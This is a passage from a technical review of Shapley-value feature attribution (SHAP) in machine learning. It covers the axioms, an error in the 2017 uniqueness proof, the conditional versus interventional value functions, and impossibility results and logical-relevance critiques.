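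- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the scores of the features present add up to the model's output. This is efficiency.
- Missingness: a feature that the original input lacks, such as a failed measurement, scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, its score doesn't fall. This is strong monotonicity.

Missingness resembles the null player axiom but is much weaker, because it doesn't constrain the value given to a feature that is present but has no effect. In the phrase "not very good", for example, all three words are present, so missingness doesn't constrain any of their values. The 2017 paper leaves symmetry off the list, describing it as redundant in this setting and referring to a proof in its supplement.

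It isn't redundant. A rule that always credits words in the order "not", "very", "good" gives them scores of −1, 0 and 0, which add up to −1, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because each score is one of that word's marginal contributions and can't fall if all of them rise or stay the same. The rule meets all three properties as printed, yet its scores are not the Shapley values.

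Van Batenburg gives a counterexample of this kind, with two features that each score 1 alone and score 3 together. They are interchangeable, but removing them in a fixed order assigns 2 to one and 1 to the other. A web comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, proves more generally that any weighted average over orders meets the printed conditions if the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. It traces the mistake to a line in the supplement's proof that assumes the features' names cannot affect their scores. Van Batenburg finds the error at the same step, where the proof swaps two features and needs symmetry to justify the result.

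Weighted averages over orders are not the only rules that fit the three printed properties, a question the comment leaves open. For example, one could compute the Shapley values and then, for every model, add 100 to the score for "not" and subtract 100 from the score for "very". The total stays the same, and adding a constant to a score can't make it fall when contributions rise. Under this rule a "not" with no effect on the output would score 100, so the three properties don't guarantee the null player axiom.

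The formula in the 2017 theorem has a separate error. It multiplies contributions to coalitions that include feature i by the weights for coalitions that exclude it. In an example by van Batenburg, the printed formula gives two features 1/2 each, although the total to divide is 2. Applying it to "not very good" requires the factorial of −1, which is undefined. According to the comment, whose author discussed the theorem with Lundberg and Lee, they acknowledge a typo in this formula in their errata.

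Restoring symmetry over all features can give wrong scores when the input lacks some of them. Suppose an input has feature 1 but lacks feature 2, and the two are interchangeable in the model. Missingness gives feature 2 a score of zero, so symmetry would give feature 1 zero as well, even if it accounts for the whole output. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that the input contains, and proves that these two conditions, together with local accuracy and missingness, single out the Shapley value.

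None of this changes any SHAP values, since their definition already gives every order equal weight. It does weaken the 2017 paper's argument against other methods. The paper concluded that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, but such a method may violate only symmetry.

### Should explanations obey the axioms?

Efficiency puts the scores in the same unit as the model's output. If a model predicts a loan of $20,000 and the baseline prediction is $12,000, the attributions sum to exactly $8,000. An analyst can add the scores of several features and say how much of the difference they account for. Kumar and colleagues interpret these scores as an answer to why the model gave this output and not the average one. They point out that the average may be a poor comparison, because there may be no real case that produces it. Efficiency matters less to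 users who only want a ranking. Li and colleagues regard it as a mere normalization in that case and cite experiments in which semivalues that don't satisfy it often did better on practical tasks.

The null player axiom is the least controversial of the four. An auditor checking whether a model uses an applicant's postcode needs a score of zero to be possible. But the axiom guarantees a score of zero only for features that have no effect under the chosen value function, so its practical meaning depends on what replaces a hidden feature.

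Additivity is convenient for models that sum the outputs of simpler ones. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small trees, so one can explain each tree separately and add the results. Li and colleagues call this the one inarguable merit of linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity. Additivity also rules out some useless explanations. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A method that gave equal shares to all players except null players would ignore the coefficients, and Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary to prevent this.

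Kumar and colleagues object that the sum of two games has no clear meaning in general. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who described additivity as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. They also give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then gets the same Shapley value, even if one feature's value is far larger than the others. This is a fair complaint about the Shapley value but not about additivity. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so the features are interchangeable, and efficiency and symmetry alone force the equal split.

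Li and colleagues give a more direct example. They judge a ranking by adding players from the top down and summing the scores at each step, so rankings that reach high scores early do better. In two four-player games, the Shapley values give the best possible rankings, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3, 4 respectively. But when the games are added together, the Shapley values rank the players 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of the 24 possible rankings. A random search found this example instantly, so such cases are probably not rare. However, the test uses only the coalitions along a single path, whereas the Shapley value averages over all coalitions and was never meant to find the best path.

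By Young's theorem, any rule other than the Shapley value that keeps efficiency and symmetry must break strong monotonicity, so dropping additivity means losing strong monotonicity too. Li and colleagues discuss one such rule, the egalitarian least core, a nonlinear alternative that chooses scores to make the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. Under this rule, a feature's score can fall even when its contributions all rise or stay the same. That seems a worse fault in an explanation than relying on an awkward sum of games.

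### Dropping symmetry

The case for symmetry is that an explanation shouldn't depend on the features' labels or order. Rearranging the columns of a table doesn't change what the model does, and an analyst who knows nothing else about the features has no reason to favour one order over another.

Often the analyst does know something else. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives a made-up example in which an analyst judges whether a health worker has COVID-19. The starting probability is 0.10. With no dry cough, a fever and a positive swab test, it rises to 0.98. Fever adds 0.10 if the analyst learns of it first, but only 0.03 right after the swab result. Its Shapley value is about 0.07. If the swab always comes last in practice, only two orders are realistic, and averaging over just those two raises fever's score to 0.10 and lowers the swab's from 0.84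 to 0.83.

The comment argues that symmetry has a weaker justification here than in game theory. A team can subtract the cost of recruiting a member from the value it produces, so the order of recruitment need not matter. The cost of a medical test is in dollars and the prediction is a probability, so one can't subtract the cost from the prediction. The usual order of testing may carry information about cost that the value function leaves out.

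Causal knowledge is another reason to prefer some orders. Kumar and colleagues describe asymmetric Shapley values, proposed in 2019 by Christopher Frye, Ilya Feige and Colin Rowat, which average over only some of the orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If one feature fully determines another, the cause can receive all the credit. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom still hold, because they hold in each order separately.

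This can help with redundant features. Suppose a score is 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Adding C, an exact copy of B, changes the values to 1/3 each, and A loses credit although nothing about A has changed. If C always comes last, it gets zero and the other two return to 1/2. Kumar and colleagues write that the remaining features keep their scores once the method accounts for C being an effect of B, but this depends on the weights given to the orders. Three orders put B before C, and weighting them equally gives A 1/3 and B 2/3.

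Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation of asymmetric values. Two analysts who disagree about what causes what could explain the same output differently, even if they agree on every masked score. Equal weights avoid that dispute, but they give orders that both analysts might consider unrealistic as much weight as any other.

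## What it means for a feature to be missing

The axioms determine how to divide a game's payout among its players, but they don't determine the game, which depends on what replaces a hidden feature. Each choice of replacement produces a different value function with its own Shapley values.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several methods that use Shapley values to explain the same kind of prediction but give very different results. They think this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for any one method. That goes a little too far, since the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the value of a given game, though it doesn't help anyone choose between games.

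### Three value functions

In the formulas below, x is the input being explained, b is a fixed baseline input, and X is a case drawn at random from the data.

- Single baseline: v(S) = f(x on S, b elsewhere). Every hidden feature takes its value from b.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ]. Hidden features take their values from random cases, whatever the kept values are, and v(S) is the average output.
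- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X = x on S ]. The average covers only cases that match the kept values.

Suppose an analyst hides the income of a loan applicant who is a 19-year-old student. With a single baseline, every masked run might use an income of $40,000. The interventional version draws incomes from all applicants, including surgeons in their fifties, while the conditional version draws them from other 19-year-old students.

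A single baseline suits a specific comparison. For a rejected applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could do differently.

Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that interventional Shapley values are averages of single-baseline Shapley values over all the cases that might serve as the baseline. The average can hide large individual attributions. In one example, a model predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a particular hour. The hour of the day had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the single-baseline comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because the positive and negative values mostly cancelled out.

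Merrick and Taly recommend choosing a comparison group that fits the question. They explained why a loan model gave one rejected application a score of 0.28. When they compared the application with all applications, the applicant's income, credit score and debt ratio each had an attribution of about zero. Each attribution rose to between 0.02 and 0.03 when they compared it with accepted applications only.

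All three value functions appear in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version, which is hard to compute, and then simplified it in two steps:

E[ f(X) | X = x on S ] ≈ E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ] ≈ f(x on S, average of X elsewhere).

The first step assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional version into the interventional one. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so the only baseline needed is the average input. In practice, Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, uses the interventional version, so Kumar and colleagues list it as a method that is defined with one value function and computed with another.

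Tree SHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees, is harder to classify. Its original form fills in hidden features using the proportions of training examples that reached each leaf of a tree. Kumar and colleagues class it as conditional but note that it can't credit a feature the trees don't use. Covert and colleagues put it in a category of its own. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "SHAP values" which value function an analyst used, although Sarpong and Commey say that choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

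### A feature the model never uses

The interventional and conditional versions agree when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example with dependent features. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value in the data. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. For the input (1, 1), the coalitions have these scores.

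| Features kept | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The conditional and interventional versions differ only in the row that keeps just the second feature. Whenever the second feature is 1 in the data, the first is 1 too, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional version draws the first feature independently of the second, and half of the draws are 0.

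In the conditional version, the second feature adds 1/2 when it joins first and 0 when it joins last, so it gets the average, 1/4. The first feature also gets 1/4. In the interventional version, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets 0.

The conditional result doesn't violate the null player axiom, because adding the second feature to the empty coalition raises the conditional v by 1/2. Janzing and colleagues accept this, but they think users care about whether the model itself depends on the feature.

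The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Merrick and Taly imagine a moving company whose applicants are 50% men who are good lifters, 40% men who are not, and 10% women, none of whom are good lifters. One model recommends every man, and another recommends only men who are good lifters. The table shows Shapley values for a man who is a good lifter. The first four rows are Merrick and Taly's, and the last uses a single baseline.

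| Source of hidden values | First model: male | First model: lifter | Second model: male | Second model: lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional draws | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Interventional draws | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Separate draw for each feature | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All combinations equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| A woman who is not a good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

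The values in each row satisfy the axioms for that row's game. Merrick and Taly object most to the conditional values for the first model, which make it appear to weigh sex and lifting ability equally when it considers only sex.

The interventional values for the second model also look odd at first. The model treats its two inputs alike, yet being a good lifter gets nine times as much credit as being male, because 90% of the applicants are men and only half are good lifters. Merrick and Taly regard this as an artifact of the data. Janzing and colleagues defend the same behaviour in a similar example. They argue that if the task is to explain why an output differs from the average output, a feature value further from its own average should get more of the credit.

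### Inputs as causes

Janzing and colleagues base their case for the interventional version on causality. Researchers in that field distinguish between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value, which they write as do(X = x). Learning that an applicant owns a house changes what one expects the applicant to earn. Typing "owns a house" into the loan model's form doesn't change the income entered on the next line. An explanation of the model concerns the effect of what goes into the form, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution:

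E[ output | do(X = x on S) ] = E[ f(x on S, X elsewhere) ].

The argument requires only that the numbers entered into the model cause its output, which is true of any model. It doesn't require knowing how income and house ownership affect each other in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that what Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation is the right definition, and they warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

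Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Apart from sampling error, the interventional version gives this value for every linear model, so it was bound to do well.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that unused features also get credit on real data. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten features, but it used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

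They also found that taking conditional averages directly from a dataset can fail when features are continuous. Often no two patients share exactly the same value, so the only matching record is the patient's own. Whichever feature is added first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Counting similar patients as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar a patient must be to count.

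### Combinations that never occur

Breaking the correlations between features is a problem because it gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the first two, X₃ = X₁ · X₂. For the input (2, 3, 6), hiding the third feature and drawing −1 for it gives (2, 3, −1), which can't occur. The model's output for this impossible input depends on how it happens to extrapolate, but it still counts towards the explanation of the ordinary input (2, 3, 6).

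Inputs like this are out-of-distribution, and a single baseline produces them too. For example, a photograph of a dog with half of its pixels set to grey is unlike anything in most training sets. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model that matches the true function on all realistic inputs but not elsewhere. Its outputs are correct in use, but its interventional Shapley values may be very different from those of the true function. Someone can also exploit this to build a model whose explanations hide the features it relies on.

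In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues measured how often such inputs lead to wrong explanations in an outlier-detection task. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if the first five features had the five largest attributions.

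By this test, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The interventional draws often combined readings of 0 with readings of 1, and the detector classed these mixtures as outliers, so hiding features created the kind of anomaly that the explanation was supposed to locate.

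This is better evidence than a test on linear models, because the standard of correctness comes from how the data was generated and not from either value function. But that standard only identifies the features that made a point unusual in the data, and the detector might have given weight to others. Frye and colleagues also knew the exact conditional distributions because they had created the data, whereas users normally have to estimate them.

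### Staying close to real data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional average as the best guess at the model's output given only the kept features, because it has the smallest expected squared error. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional averaging is the only way to hide features that is consistent with the axioms of probability.

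The difficulty is estimation. With d features there are 2ᵈ coalitions, and each calls for its own conditional distribution. One of the methods that Aas and colleagues propose weights every training example by its similarity to the input on the kept features:

weight = exp(−D² / 2σ²),

where D is the distance between the two on those features and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small σ uses only a few close matches, so the estimate is noisy. A very large σ gives all examples the same weight, which brings back the interventional version. Their other proposals include assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, for which the conditional distributions have exact formulas.

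Aas and colleagues tested these estimates on a linear model with three features, taking the conditional Shapley values as the truth. Kernel SHAP did worse than all of their alternatives once the correlation between the features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues had also used linear models, but took the interventional answer as the truth, and got the opposite result. Neither experiment can show which version is right, because each measures only how well a method approximates the answer the researchers had already chosen.

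Frye and colleagues offer an argument that doesn't depend on choosing what counts as the truth. If two models give the same output on every realistic input, their conditional explanations are the same too. In the example with two identical features, a model that outputs the second feature gives the same output on realistic inputs as the model that outputs the first. For the input (1, 1), the conditional version gives each feature 1/4 under both models. The interventional version gives 1/2 to whichever feature the model's formula contains, although nobody could tell which one that is from the model's outputs on realistic inputs.

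The conditional version therefore measures how much a feature tells us about the output, whether or not the model uses that feature directly. If a model has learned the true probabilities, v(S) is the probability of the label given the features in S, and the explanation describes the data as much as the model. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use. They explained a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The average gain in accuracy from adding a drug agreed with the conditional Shapley values. In the same test, Tree SHAP roughly followed the interventional values.

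### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general. They recommend interventional values for questions about a particular model, which they expect to cover most uses, and conditional values for questions about the world the data describes.

Their example of a question about a model comes from a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, and set up to ten features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. However, in a logistic regression model, the interventional attribution is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average, so the test was almost certain to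 favor that ranking.

For the other kind of question, Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their conditional values recovered more of the 40, because genes that the model had dropped could still get credit. Switching to Elastic Net also helped. This related form of regression spreads its weights over correlated features, so even interventional values divided the credit among them.

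The distinction between model and data also clarifies a disagreement about fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees credit given to an excluded feature, such as race, will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues see the same credit as a way to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for race, such as postcode. An interventional score of zero can show that changing the race entry alone has no effect, even if the predictions are related to race. A conditional score can reveal that relation, but not whether the model used race itself or a stand-in, so an auditor may need both scores.

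*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice between the two versions as still under debate.

### Adding a copy of a feature

The conditional version can give credit to features the model doesn't use, so someone has to decide which features to include in the explanation. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data from 25,535 people, using four features but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the other features became less important.

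Kumar and colleagues work out what happens when the extra feature is an exact copy. Suppose a model has features A and B, and C always equals B. Once B or C is in a coalition, adding the other has no effect on the conditional value function. A joins before both copies in a third of the orders, and after at least one of them in the rest. B contributes only when it joins before C. The Shapley values are therefore

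φ(A) = 1/3 × [v(A) − v(empty)] + 2/3 × [v(AB) − v(B)]

φ(B) = φ(C) = 1/3 × [v(B) − v(empty)] + 1/6 × [v(AB) − v(A)].

Without C, all of these weights would be 1/2. For example, if A and B each raise the expected output by 6 alone, and together they raise it by 8, each gets 4. Adding C lowers A's share to about 3.33 and gives B and C about 2.33 each. The information in B is now credited with a total of about 4.67, up from 4, although no prediction has changed. If A and B reinforce each other, adding 2 each alone but 8 together, the copy raises A's share from 4 to about 4.67.

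The interventional version avoids this if the model ignores C, because C then gets zero and the other shares stay the same. If the model uses both copies, the shares depend on how it combines them, and hiding one copy but not the other creates inputs that never occur.

The choice of features also accounts for an apparent failure of additivity that Sundararajan and Najmi report for the conditional version. They explain y² with y as the only feature, x with x as the only feature, and x + y² with both. The attributions for y² and x don't add up to those for x + y², but they do if all three explanations include both features. In that case, y gets 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for x + y².

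Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect fairness audits. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two auditors could examine the same model and report different numbers for B only because one of them included C.

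## What Shapley values provably cannot tell

A value function and a list of features determine a single set of Shapley values, but many different value functions have the same Shapley values. With n features, there are 2ⁿ coalition scores but only n attributions. Several questions that people try to answer with SHAP depend on the information lost in this reduction.

### Different games, same values

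Suppose a second model scores "not very good" the same way as the first, except that its score is 10 points higher when exactly one word is present and 10 points lower when exactly two are.

| Words kept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | 9 |
| very | 0 | 10 |
| good | 2 | 12 |
| not very | −1 | −11 |
| not good | −2 | −12 |
| very good | 4 | −6 |
| not very good | −1 | −1 |

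Both models have Shapley values of −17/6 for "not", 2/3 for "very" and 7/6 for "good". Subtracting the first model's scores from the second's gives a game in which any single word scores 10, any two words score −10, and the empty and full phrases score 0. The words are interchangeable in this game and their values must sum to 0, so the axioms give each word a value of zero. Adding this game to the first model produces the second, so by additivity both models have the same Shapley values.

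Yet deleting "not" from the full phrase raises the first model's score from −1 to 4 and lowers the second's from −1 to −6. The Shapley values alone are not enough to predict either result.

As with Shapley values, any other linear rule that turns 2ⁿ scores into n numbers must give some different games the same result. The Banzhaf values of these two models differ by 5 points for every word, but other pairs of games have identical Banzhaf values. Methods that also report interactions preserve more of the table, but their explanations are longer.

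The missing information can matter even to someone who only wants a ranking. The ranking test from Li and colleagues adds features from the top of the ranking down and sums the scores after each addition. For the first model, the Shapley ranking is "good", "very", "not", and its sum of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 is the highest of the six possible orders. Adding 10 points to the first model's scores for "very" alone and for "not good" again leaves the Shapley values unchanged, but the best order becomes "very", "good", "not", with a sum of 13. The Shapley ranking still gets 5, which is now the second-lowest sum.

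Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for three or more features. One can divide the possible orders into at least two groups such that, for any game and any of the groups, one can change the scores so that every best order is in that group and all the Shapley values stay the same. The Shapley values therefore can't show which group contains the best order.

In practice, the loss from using a linear rule varies a lot between datasets. Li and colleagues explained boosted-tree models on 12 datasets and compared six nonlinear rules with 11 linear ones, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The best nonlinear rule beat the best linear one on 10 datasets. The gain was 40% on a letter-recognition dataset but less than 2% on six of the others.

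### Size and direction

Kumar and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the model multiplies independent, zero-centred features and every feature gets an equal share of the output. If the model computes x₁ · x₂ · x₃ and the input is (1, 2, 50), the output is 100 and each feature gets a third of it. The input (10, 10, 1) would produce the same explanation.

Equal shares don't show how the output responds to a change in each feature. At (1, 2, 50), raising x₁ by 1 adds 100 to the output, while raising x₃ by 1 adds 2. The example's zero averages are realistic, since analysts often rescale features this way, but fully independent features are less common.

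The sign of a Shapley value can mislead too. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, a model with one feature computes

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

and x follows a standard normal distribution in the data. The average output is 0, because (x − 1)² averages 2. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value is +2. This person might reason that 1 is above average, that the attribution is positive, and that a higher x would therefore help. But the function peaks at x = 1, and any change lowers the output.

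The same reasoning would be correct for a linear model, where the attribution is the coefficient times the difference between x and its average. It fails here because the attribution compares x = 1 with the whole distribution and contains no information about the slope at that point.

Choosing a more desirable comparison case doesn't solve the problem. A rejected applicant could use an accepted applicant as the baseline. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of switching one feature to the accepted applicant's value is only one of the marginal contributions averaged in the Shapley value. The others are the effects of the same switch after other features have changed.

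### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are possible at any input. It considers users with a specific question about how the model behaves near that input. In algorithmic recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. Another user might check whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a spurious feature, such as a watermark.

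In each case the user has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near the input, for example whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user may apply any decision rule to the attributions. The theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness, which is another name for efficiency, and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the input.

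The theorem makes two assumptions.

- The feature can take any value in an interval around its current one, and the baseline distribution puts some probability on values in that interval beyond the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that show either behaviour near the input and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

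Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognizes the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. Under the two assumptions,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin without looking at the attributions already achieves a total of 1.

A one-feature model is enough to show the construction. Suppose the feature's current value is 0.1 and its baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. By efficiency, the attribution is f(0.1) minus the average of f. For f(x) = x, the attribution is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. Another function equals −x up to x = 0.3 and then falls more steeply, with a slope of about −2.63. Its value at 0.1 is −0.1 and its average is −0.2, so its attribution is also 0.1. SHAP therefore gives the same explanation for a function that rises everywhere and one that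 falls everywhere.

The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the desired behaviour near the input and change the function further away until its average over the baseline produces whatever attribution they want. If there are more features, they use a model that ignores all but one, and linearity assigns the whole difference to that feature. Any summary of a model will be the same for some pairs of models, but the theorem shows that these pairs can differ on exactly the question the user is asking.

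Bilodeau and colleagues also consider random models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope disagree in sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Their main text omits a necessary condition on the baseline values. The result holds if these values average zero, but if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 and n = 2, the signs disagree only about 3% of the time.

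With a single baseline, every masked run gives the feature either its current value or its baseline value. Even the full list of coalition scores, before any averaging, therefore contains no information about the model's output at a slightly higher value. RISE with binary masks has the same limitation, although the theorem doesn't apply to it because its scores aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues list RISE among methods that have outperformed SHAP on many tasks in experiments, but no theory establishes when those methods are reliable.

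### Experiments on trained networks

A theorem about the worst-case model doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

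For each network, they took 20 test inputs and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They recorded whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict these results from the attributions, using 40 different thresholds, and plotted how often the predictions were right and wrong.

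The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients, a smoothed version of them, and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance.

The test of direction was harder on SHAP than necessary. It used the rule that raising a feature would help whenever its SHAP value exceeded a threshold, regardless of whether the feature was above or below its average. In a linear model, a feature with a positive coefficient has a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average, so this rule would be close to chance even for linear models, where also checking the average would always give the right answer. The same weakness may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no feature can be below its minimum.

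The sensitivity test used only the size of the attribution, so it avoids this problem, and its results are better evidence that SHAP values are a poor guide to the effects of small changes. The image results are harder to interpret because they concern small changes to single pixels, while the SHAP software explained images by hiding groups of pixels.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a specific question first, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To check whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can run it on random values of the feature from the range of interest and see whether the output changes by more than a set amount. This test never flags an insensitive model, and more runs make it more likely to detect a sensitive one, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

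In one example, a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing the pixel values by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of sensitive models. With the same numbers, the formula for a single feature gives 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

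Even 20,000 runs is not many compared with SHAP, which used up to 50,000 masked inputs per explanation in the experiments on tables (up to 500 coalitions with 100 baseline cases each). But a SHAP explanation covers all the features at once and doesn't require the user to have a question in mind, so direct queries are better suited to testing a suspicion than to finding one.

The theorem is also less relevant to masked words than to numbers in a table, because it concerns small changes to a feature's value, and a word in a masking experiment is either present or hidden. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it for continuous inputs and expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which excludes features with only two states.

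A similar problem exists for words. The two models of "not very good" have identical Shapley values, but deleting "not" has opposite effects in them. However, running a model once without a word is enough to measure the effect of deleting it. If a model has no interactions between words, each word's Shapley value is exactly the effect of deleting it, so the risk of being misled by Shapley values depends on how strongly the words interact.

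Bilodeau and colleagues criticize a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. The theorem about small changes isn't the best reason to doubt that conclusion, because a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. A simpler reason is that a value near zero can be an average of positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

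### Features that logic calls irrelevant

Other critics compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from formal logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define relevance using sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a feature should score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

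Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, work through a decision tree with four binary features that violates this. The tree behaves like an alarm that sounds (output 1) only if it is armed and exactly one of its three sensors is on. They explain the case where the alarm is armed, all the sensors are off, and the output is 0.

The alarm stays silent when all three sensors are off, whether or not it is armed. No set of features that leaves out a sensor guarantees silence, so being armed is irrelevant. But being armed has a Shapley value of 0.17, while each sensor has −0.12, so the irrelevant feature has the largest value in absolute terms.

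The value function here is the average output over all settings of the hidden features, equally weighted. The alarm sounds in 3 of its 16 possible settings, and in 3 of the 8 where it is armed. Learning that it is armed therefore doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The feature gets its high score from this gain and similar gains when some of the sensors are already known.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. By the same measure, a relevant feature had a Shapley value of exactly zero in 11.9% of the functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in 1.9%. Across individual explanations, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in at most 10% of cases and ranked first in about 0.2%.

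A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), proves that for every number of features from four upwards, there is a function in which an irrelevant feature ranks first. The construction generalizes the alarm, with one feature acting as the master switch. The proof doesn't show how often trained models behave this way.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example. If x₁ is 1, the model outputs 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ alone guarantees the output, so changing x₂ alone has no effect. Yet x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ gets 0.25. The value for x₁ is 0 because x₁ contributes +0.25 when it is added first and −0.25 when it is added after x₂, and the two cancel.

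### Two different questions

These examples are a weaker objection to Shapley values if Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. A Shapley value measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, averaged over what else might already be known. An armed alarm is more likely to sound than one in a random state, so being armed should get a positive Shapley value. A feature is logically relevant if it ever helps guarantee the output that actually occurred.

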